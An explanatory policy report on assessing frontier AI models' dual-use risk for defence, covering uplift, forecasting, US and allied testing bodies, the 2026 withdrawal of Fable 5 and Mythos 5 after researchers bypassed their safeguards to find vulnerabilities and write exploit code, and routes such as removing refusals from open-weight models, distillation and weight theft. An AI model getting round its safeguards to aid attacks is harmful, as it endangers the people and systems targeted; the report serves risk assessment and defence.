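# Dual-Use Risk Assessment for Frontier AI in Defence: Anticipating Adversarial Uses and the Role of Forecasting

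## What does dual-use risk assessment mean for a frontier AI model?

Dual-use risk assessment means judging in advance what harm people could do with a technology that also has legitimate uses. Governments have long made such assessments for pathogens, chemicals and machine tools, and they now make them for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. These models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, write text and software, answer technical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The assessor asks what an adversary (a hostile state, a criminal group, a terrorist) could achieve with the model, how likely an attempt is, and how bad the result would be. The answers inform decisions about who may use a model, what safeguards it has (refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring meant to stop harmful use), and which attacks the armed forces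 prepare for.

### The two senses of "dual use"

*Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) traces the term "dual use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also have peaceful purposes. In export control, the term still means that an item has both civilian and military uses. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a think-tank brief, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. Debates about technology and society use the term more broadly, for anything with a good, or at least harmless, main purpose and a harmful secondary use that its makers did not intend.

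Some cases fall under only one of these definitions. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had used Claude to plan and run parts of an extortion campaign, including choosing which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. No army took part, so this is dual use only in the wider sense. US policy has also leaned toward the wider sense. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, applied the label "dual-use foundation model" to models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. CFG notes that the EU's AI Act does not call models dual-use.

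Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that many ordinary goods are misused, such as the Toyota pick-up trucks used by ISIS. They argue that AI differs because it lowers the skill needed for some sophisticated attacks and lets a small group operate at a much larger scale. It may also create new ways to cause harm. In one experiment, generative AI proved able to design new toxic molecules.

Export controls handle such a technology badly because they work mainly from lists. Kolja Brockmann, who studies these controls at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explained in 2026 that governments control software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, and technical information that the item requires to reach its controlled performance. Both tests require a tie to a particular item, such as a missile seeker, and a general-purpose model has none. The same parameters, unmodified,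 help a student with radar homework and an engineer with a weapon. Software in the public domain is generally exempt, which would probably exempt many open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), although these are the hardest for a developer to recall.

Catch-all rules can cover items that aren't on the control lists by looking at their end use, but applying them requires knowing who is using the model and for what. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test in which researchers at the Law Reform Institute put plain questions to models from four leading US developers, without trying to bypass safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably fall under US arms-export rules in at least one category of military equipment. The researchers didn't build anything to check whether the information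 was correct, so the test is better evidence of a legal problem than of a military one.

The mismatch became concrete on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The department had for years advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export. One of the rules it cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only the model's replies and never its parameters, so treating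 a reply as a release of the technology is "a considerable stretch". Two weeks after the order, the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction. It lifted the whole directive less than three weeks after issuing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### Capability, uplift and risk

In that dispute, officials were largely concerned with capability and Anthropic with uplift. According to Mayer Brown's account of public reporting, officials acted after hearing that researchers had found a way past the safeguards to the model's full cyber abilities, which included finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already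 known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer and could judge only the evidence it had seen. Both sides could still have been right, but neither statement is yet an estimate of risk.

Capability is what a model can do. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) define "raw capability" as a system's power to harm or protect before anyone adds safeguards, and they stress that the same power usually serves both attack and defence. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help an owner repair them or an intruder exploit them.

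Uplift is how much more an adversary can achieve with the model than with the other means available. A model that can recite a chemistry textbook is capable, but it gives little uplift to anyone who can borrow the book. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency, warns that bad actors may already have tools that serve them better than a model does. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that the most direct way to measure uplift is a trial that gives one group the model, withholds it from another and compares their performance.

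A model's assessed risk depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) asks whether models pose risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define marginal risk as the increase over existing models as well as other technologies, and Anthropic used that stricter comparison in June. The stricter comparison can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each of ten successive models adds 10% to what an adversary could do with the one before, every release looks minor next to its predecessor, yet the tenth leaves the adversary about 2.6 times as effective as at the start (1.1¹⁰). Comparison with rival models seems reasonable for deciding whether to release one model, but it is the wrong comparison for a defence planner,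 who has to face the total risk.

Risk adds the questions of whether anyone will try and what it would cost. Bengio and colleagues define it as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. For a deliberate attack the usual first approximation is:

risk = probability of attack × probability of success × consequence

The middle term is the chance that an attempt succeeds. In a hypothetical case, a hostile group might try to shut down the computers that run a military port.

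| Situation | Attack within a year | Success if tried | Damage | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI model | 10% | 20% | $50m | $1.0m |
| Model makes the attack more effective | 10% | 30% | $50m | $1.5m |
| Model also attracts more attackers | 15% | 30% | $50m | $2.25m |
| Same, but the port can run on paper | 15% | 30% | $10m | $0.45m |

Testing the model can inform only the success column, where the rise from 20% to 30% is the uplift. Estimates for the attack column have to come from knowledge of people's intentions, and the damage column depends on the port. In the last row, the adversary has the full benefit of the model, yet the risk is less than half what it was without AI. This illustrates NIST's point that misuse risk depends on more than the model, because harm usually requires a chain of tasks, only some of which the model helps with, and often physical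 materials that other controls already restrict.

Analysts sometimes state the result as a ratio, here 1.5 for the second row and 2.25 for the third. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for a set of cyberattack scenarios and finds that the AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in nearly all of them, with the largest increase in a phishing scenario. Such estimates go out of date quickly. Those for a scenario of attacks on large infrastructure rested on the judgement that current AI could not yet help meaningfully with sophisticated exploits. Six months later, the Commerce Department restricted two models after reports of that ability.

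An expected loss also doesn't show how large or how likely the possible losses are. The $2.25m in the third row represents a 4.5% chance of losing $50m and a 95.5% chance of losing nothing, and a commander may care far more than an accountant about the chance of losing $50m. Critics also object that an adversary who reacts to defences has no fixed probability of attacking.

### What is particular to defence

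Defence assessors use the same formula with worse inputs. Their adversaries include states, which can spend years on one target and combine a model with their own specialists, laboratories and spies. NIST's guide treats criminal organisations and nation states as separate threat profiles, and notes that they would use automated discovery of software flaws differently. It also advises testers to allow for the possibility that an adversary will put more effort than they did into drawing out a model's abilities. With a state, that gap may be very wide. But a state with good specialists might gain less from a model because it can already do the work. The 2025 cyber estimates showed no clear relation between an attacker's skill and the uplift, so it would be unwise to assume that skilled attackers gain either more or less.

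States can also train their own models or download open-weight ones, and an American developer's safeguards do not restrain them if they do. Just Security observes that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot operate without comparable export restrictions. Export law calls this "foreign availability" but applies the term to one item at a time. The planner must therefore estimate both what a rival gains from access to a domestic model and what the rival could do without it. The second estimate may concern a system that nobody on the defending side has tested.

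Much of the evidence is secret. NIST notes that knowledge about chemical and biological weapons is often closely guarded and that developers may lack the expertise to judge those risks. Government agencies hold information about threat actors and past incidents that developers do not see. A developer is well placed to estimate the change in the probability of success, and a government the probability of attack, but each needs the other's estimate to multiply the two as the formula requires. The June directive is a small example of this problem. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company had to infer what it was responding to.

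Finally, armed forces have to plan for events that have not happened. Unlike an insurer, a defence ministry cannot turn down a risk for lack of data. The absence of past attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an attack had a 2% chance of occurring each year, the chance of seeing none in thirty years would still be more than half.

Dual-use assessment concerns AI as an adversary's tool, so attacks on the military's own AI systems are a separate subject. In such an attack, an enemy might corrupt the data behind a target-recognition system, or plant hidden instructions in a document that a staff officer's AI assistant will read. The term "threat modelling" can refer to both subjects, since Bengio and colleagues define it to cover a system's vulnerabilities as well as its possible misuse. Stealing a model's parameters in order to use them is a dual-use risk.

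### Red-teaming, forecasts and how to score them

"Red-teaming" has two meanings, and people in defence tend to understand it differently from people at AI companies. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour to Kriegsspiel, a war game of the early nineteenth-century Prussian army in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation's simulations for the US government used red for the Soviet Union. After the intelligence failures that preceded the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US military set up units and a school at Fort Leavenworth to train officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. A red team in this sense argues that the staff has overlooked something.

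In AI companies, the term usually means having people attack a model to see whether they can make it misbehave. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had outside organisations and government testers spend thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. Majumdar and colleagues complain that this narrower practice has displaced the older one, and their complaint has merit for defence purposes. An assessment may assume the wrong adversary or the wrong route of attack even when testers fail to get past the model's safeguards, and more hours of testing would not reveal the mistake.

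A forecast differs from a scenario in a similar way. A scenario is a story about how events could unfold, which planners use to test their arrangements. It needs no probability. A forecast attaches a probability to a defined event by a set date, such as "a 5% chance that an intrusion closes this port for more than a day before the end of 2027". Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of about 33%, so planners should not treat how convincing it feels as an estimate of its probability.

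A forecaster usually starts from a base rate, the frequency of the event in comparable cases. If 40 similar ports suffered four disabling intrusions in ten years, the base rate is four in 400 port-years, or 1% a year for each port. The first row of the table above implies 2% (10% × 20%), so whoever made that estimate would have to explain why this port's risk is twice the base rate.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 20% chance, about ten should occur. If 25 do, the forecaster has been underestimating the danger.

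The Brier score measures the error of a single forecast as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. A forecaster's record is their average score over many questions, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

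Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose two of ten possible attacks take place. A forecaster who gave each attack a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated, with an average squared error of 0.16, but does not help decide which targets to protect. A forecaster who gave 80% to the two that occurred and 5% to the other eight has an average squared error of 0.01.

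## Who assesses frontier models for defence, and what decisions follow?

In the United States, no single body estimates the whole risk. Testers in the Commerce Department measure what models can do, the security agencies know more about who might attack, and the Pentagon studies what rivals may build next. A White House task force has been responsible for planning the response since October 2026.

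| Body | Where it sits | What it assesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI (Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | Commerce Department | Abilities and safeguards of commercial models |
| TRAINS Taskforce | More than 10 agencies, convened by CAISI | Dangers in particular fields, such as nuclear or biological security |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Department of Defense | Whether a model's hacking ability passes a set threshold |
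| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Commerce Department | Whether an export could reach the wrong users |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Department of Defense | Future AI and adversaries' use of it |
| Cross-functional team on AI models | Department of Defense | AI that the department itself uses |
| Super Intelligence Force | White House | Risks and opportunities of AI across government |

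### Testing by agreement

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its present name in June 2025. It tests models by agreement with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

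Developers frequently give CAISI model versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers use models without safeguards to measure what an adversary could gain by stealing the parameters or defeating every protection, and they test models with safeguards on to measure how much the protections hinder an attacker. Defence planners need both results, and neither predicts the other well. CAISI's agreements with developers also provide for testing in classified settings, which matters when the correct answer to a test question is secret.

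CAISI relies on the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) for expertise in particular weapons and targets. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its founding members included the NSA, the Pentagon's AI office, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They develop new tests, run red-teaming exercises and jointly assess risks in fields from chemical weapons to conventional military capabilities. TRAINS is therefore a natural place to combine a tester's estimate of how much a model adds to an adversary's capabilities with an intelligence agency's estimate of who would use it.

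### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The process also sets a threshold for designating models as "covered frontier models", and the director of the NSA decides which models meet it.

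The same departments had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model they are still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. This section of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that gave real help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, even though TRAINS also works on biology. The narrow scope reflects the order's origin, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities.

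Opinions differed on the order's significance. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praised the benchmark as the foundation that any workable mandatory system would need, and a stronger one than Biden's 2023 order had provided. Just Security observed that the administration could not have created a licence without a new law from Congress or an existing statute to rely on, and the order invoked no such statute.

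The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who may read it. A developer that hasn't seen the framework can't know whether it will cover the developer's next model.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

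On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an executive order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department issued a directive that required a licence. The directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, three days after releasing them. The two models are the same underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The Center for American Progress calls the directive a stark contradiction of the order, which seems too strong legally, since the disclaimer limits only what one section of the order authorises and the department relied on export-control powers. Still, a developer reading the order on 2 June would hardly have expected the directive.

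Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration said it feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get around the safeguards against malicious use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government's evidence was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw.

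Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the Amazon report showed almost no uplift over tools that anyone could already use.

Anthropic's comparison doesn't fully settle the matter, because it tested the models only on the particular flaws in the report, not on everything the technique might have made possible. The company says the technique gave no access to the abilities that set Mythos apart, but outsiders have only its word for this.

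Anthropic explains the episode by the design of its safeguards. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each exchange, deliberately block many probably harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. Someone can therefore get past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and says Amazon's finding was one. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a range of them. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped to red-team the safeguards before launch, and Anthropic says no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

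The government had therefore taken part in testing the safeguards and still withdrew the model within days of its release. More testing would not necessarily have prevented this, because nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be to justify a withdrawal. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
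- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain the technique

The first point is equivalent to uplift, measured against the stricter of the two baselines. A scale like this would give companies and officials shared terms, but someone would still have to decide which score justifies withdrawing a model. Like any comparison with existing models, it can also miss risk that builds up gradually.

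Access was restored in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners" (letter seen by Bloomberg News and reported in Fortune, 2026). Bove puts the number of these partners at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. A second letter, on 30 June, lifted the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

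The second letter rested on different grounds from the first intervention. According to Cyber Security News (2026), BIS had updated its evaluation of diversion risk, the danger that an export reaches someone it was not meant for. The letter also cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious activity involving either model, and to work with the government on how it releases future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. The models therefore returned partly because of Anthropic's promises about its conduct, which capability tests do not measure.

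Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless programming work. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described CAISI's view accurately, weak safeguards are an unlikely reason for the original withdrawal.

Outsiders can follow Anthropic's reasoning in some detail but not the government's. As of 12 June, officials had described their evidence to the company only verbally. Outsiders therefore have to reconstruct the government's case from leaked or summarised letters and from the account of Anthropic, which was subject to the order.

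Critics of the withdrawal came from more than one political camp. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentator at a technology think tank saw the withdrawal as confirming an argument they had made when Trump signed the executive order, that it really set up involuntary preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", and the Brennan Center (2026) said the "chaotic" ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

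Some critics also doubted the administration's motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". The Center for American Progress argues that this history and the secrecy leave little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt. The dispute does not prove that the security concern was a pretext, but the suspicion would have been easier to test if the administration had published its reasons.

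The same think tank concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. On 12 June officials also could not yet know how far the bypass reached, and they could undo a suspension more easily than a successful attack on a power grid. That justifies a short pause while experts check the finding, but it is a weaker reason for a ban that covered the company's own foreign staff. It also does not explain why the department withheld its reasons from the people who had to fix the problem.

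The episode changed how the next model was released. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, after sharing the list of participants with officials. Twelve days later, according to the Center for American Progress, the administration cleared a broad launch. OpenAI was under no formal order, but it had just seen a competitor lose access to its own product, which gave the request more weight. In practice, officials now influence when a leading model reaches the public and who gets it first.

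### The White House accord and task force

The administration then turned to the companies' own controls. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but called it just "a start". The audits could give defence assessors useful evidence if the findings reach the government, but the accord is voluntary, so officials cannot require companies to share them.

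Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also serve. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice advise from outside government.

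The group is chartered to plan for AI-enabled threats to society while "preventing overregulation". Clayton has said a report on risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027. The report will also cover how the government handles disclosure of security breaches, and recommend how agencies can respond better with their existing powers.

Putting the head of the intelligence community in charge could help in estimating the probability that somebody attacks, the part of the risk formula that model tests cannot supply. But Clayton has also rejected a coordinated slowdown of AI development, and he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". An assessor with that view can still judge threats soundly, but it is a reason to check whether the report weighs the danger of adversaries misusing American models as carefully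 as the danger of falling behind.

### The Pentagon's two assessments

The Pentagon's AI office mainly deploys AI. By late November 2026 it had changed its name from the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order in September told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name doesn't mark a new technology or alter existing law. Cameron Stanley runs the office and Andy Mapes is principal deputy. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) found that the office's website no longer lists anyone else, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who manages Maven, the military's main AI software for command and intelligence. These changes matter for assessment because Congress has given the head of the office legal duties under the old title.

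Those duties come from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence law that the US Congress passed in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a cross-functional team, led by the CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses or buys. The team has until 1 June 2027 to finish. The department must then assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. Major systems are roughly those that have at least 500 users and would do serious harm if they failed or were compromised. The department may accept assessments from other agencies, so a CAISI evaluation could count.

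In *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, Kraus (2026) doubts that the framework will be as cautious as the law's wording suggests. According to the Pentagon's own AI strategy, the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The assessments cover how reliable American military AI is, not what an adversary could do with a model, though they may still expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

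In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the US Congress created an AI Futures Steering Committee. The Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and second-ranking military officer lead it jointly, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services. The committee must analyse where AI is heading over several time horizons, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It must also assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, and propose defences. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report but may put the rest in a classified annex.

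The mandate has two gaps as a forecasting exercise. The law doesn't require probabilities, so the committee could satisfy it with descriptions of possible futures that nobody can later score. It also leaves AGI undefined. Kraus points out that an earlier draft defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence in most cognitive tasks. Even that definition would need to be more precise before two people could agree on whether AGI had been achieved. The committee could do more than the law requires, and readers will be able to check easily whether its published report gives probabilities for dated events.

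Two proposals from 2026 would go further. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), offered in the House, would create a permanent Pentagon cell to monitor AI development in China and other adversary states. The cell would draw on the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency and write classified assessments at least once a year. It would also judge whether American technology controls slow those adversaries down, a question the June withdrawal left unanswered. The amendment would have the Pentagon define tiers of AGI by specific dangerous abilities, including help with chemical and biological weapons, and run war games on the crises that could follow.

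In October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that these companies would have to disclose who can access a model's parameters and when its safeguards have failed. They would have 72 hours to report a theft and seven days to report a serious vulnerability. This would narrow the gap between what developers and governments know, but only for companies with large military contracts. The bill would not require disclosures from a developer of open-weight models without such a contract.

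### Buying and defending

Procurement decisions have so far depended more on who makes a model than on how it performs in tests. Section 1532 of the same defence law bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek, its funder High Flyer and, more generally, China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that the secretary can waive the ban case by case for research and evaluation. Without such waivers, the department could not easily study the models its adversaries are most likely to use.

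The treatment of Anthropic was also about trust, though in a different sense. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, but not Anthropic, to put their AI on classified networks. A presidential memorandum in June directed the national security agencies to adopt the best models quickly and from several vendors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that no company may disable or modify an AI system that US forces depend on without prior approval. Having several suppliers is a sensible precaution, since the Fable case showed that a government order can remove a model as abruptly as any vendor could.

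Of the decisions that follow from these assessments, defensive spending depends least on assessing any single model correctly. The June executive order gave the Pentagon and the civilian cyber agency CISA 30 days to prioritise the defence of their networks. It directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA, where industry and government coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also asked CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Intruders can't exploit a flaw that has been fixed, whichever model they have, so this work helps even against open-weight systems that no American agency can withdraw.

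### Britain and NATO

Britain's civilian testers are also separate from its armed forces. The AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes assessments of how AI will change the cyber threat. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI covers systems that British forces themselves develop and use, much as section 1533 does for US forces.

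NATO relies on its members for most assessments of frontier models. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 names adversaries' use of AI as a concern and calls for an alliance-wide network for testing AI, but national governments still make the decisions about releasing or exporting a model.

This leaves the allies dependent on Washington. British testers helped examine Fable 5 before its launch, but the June directive covered every foreign national, and Anthropic mentioned no exception for allied officials. One of Conner's open questions about the unpublished framework is whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, allied defence ministries may have to plan against a model's misuse using American test results they cannot check themselves.

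## How do analysts work out what an adversary could do with a model?

An allied ministry can learn from an American test result what a model can do, but not who might use it against its own country, or how. Analysts address those questions with a threat model, which sets out who attacks, with what aim and means, and through which steps. To build one, they list the possible attackers, rank them by resources, work out how each could obtain a capable model, and divide the attack into stages. They then ask at which stages the model would remove a bottleneck, a shortage of skill, time or material that holds the attacker back today.

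*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that pre-release assessments routinely leave assumptions about the adversary implicit or ungrounded. If one tester pictures a "novice" as a biology graduate and another pictures someone who left school at sixteen, they can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions without noticing why. The paper proposes describing each adversary by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time, and fixing the description before testing begins. Testers then can't redefine the adversary after seeing the results. Medical researchers register their analysis plans in advance for much the same reason.

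### Aims and resources

An actor's aim affects what kind of help it wants from a model. An extortion gang needs victims who will pay and hardly cares which ones, so it benefits from a model that can try a thousand weakly defended firms. A foreign intelligence service may want to get into one particular ministry and stay there unnoticed for years. It gains less from volume, and it has reason to avoid a commercial model whose developer can see what users do. Even so, the first large case of AI-run espionage that a developer reported involved a state-sponsored group with accounts at an American company.

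To describe an adversary's resources, many analysts use a scale from the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted attackers into five levels of operational capacity (OC). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the lowest three levels to its cyberattack scenarios.

| Level | Typical operation | People and time | Budget for the operation |
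| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | An amateur's attempt | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional crime | One to three people | About $10,000 |
| OC3 | A crime syndicate's attack | About ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1m |
| OC4 | A standard operation by a leading state service | About 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10m |
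| OC5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | About 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1bn |

Budgets rise a millionfold from the lowest level of the scale to the highest, OC5. The levels describe individual operations, so a planner can't simply assign a rival state to OC5. Even the strongest services mount only a handful of OC5 operations, so the planner has to judge whether the rival would consider a given port or ministry worth one of them.

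Nevo and colleagues built the OC scale to describe people trying to steal a model, so for dual-use work it is a poor measure of whether someone can grow a pathogen. A chemist and a hacker with $1,000 each would both count as OC1, although a model might help them very differently. The levels also assume that people do the work. If a model could replace nine of the ten professionals in an OC3 operation, a much smaller group could attempt one. Analysts can therefore express uplift as the number of levels a model raises an attacker, which they can't do with vaguer descriptions. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A planner can't tell from that phrase alone whether to think of OC3 or OC4.

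### Routes to a capable model

Most adversaries would probably begin with an ordinary account at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. All of the developer's safeguards apply to such an account, and the company can close it. But misuse can be hard to recognise, because a criminal probing a network for weaknesses may type nearly the same requests as a consultant hired by the network's owner to test it.

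Anyone who downloads an open-weight model escapes those controls. Users can switch off external filters, train away the model's refusals and add harmful abilities without the developer seeing it. The threat-actor taxonomy cites estimates that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones, but the gap can be much smaller in a particular field. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. If only a closed model's safeguards keep a dangerous ability from adversaries today, they will probably be able to download a model with a comparable ability within about a year.

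Distillation lets a developer copy some of another model's abilities without access to its parameters. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains a weaker model to predict them. The technique has ordinary uses. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek trained six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of which it had generated with its own R1 model. The same month, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models without permission. Safeguards have some effect because the copier needs accounts and has to send an unusual volume of requests. Refusals also keep dangerous answers out of the copy's training data, but the copy can still learn general programming or reasoning skills from harmless answers, and those skills can be useful in an attack.

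A thief who steals a model's parameters gets the whole model, free of account checks and monitoring. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, reports 38 distinct ways to attempt such a theft. Preventing one depends on the security of the developer's computers, buildings and staff. Refusals and filters were built for customers and do nothing to prevent theft.

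A state that trains its own models is not constrained by foreign developers' safeguards, but it may still steal their methods. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the same OC scale to the theft of research know-how and identified 44 ways to attempt it. They note that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so stolen know-how can partly make up for a shortage of chips. The experts they consulted judged that human weaknesses, including careless talk at conferences, were highly feasible for every attacker from OC1 to OC5 to exploit.

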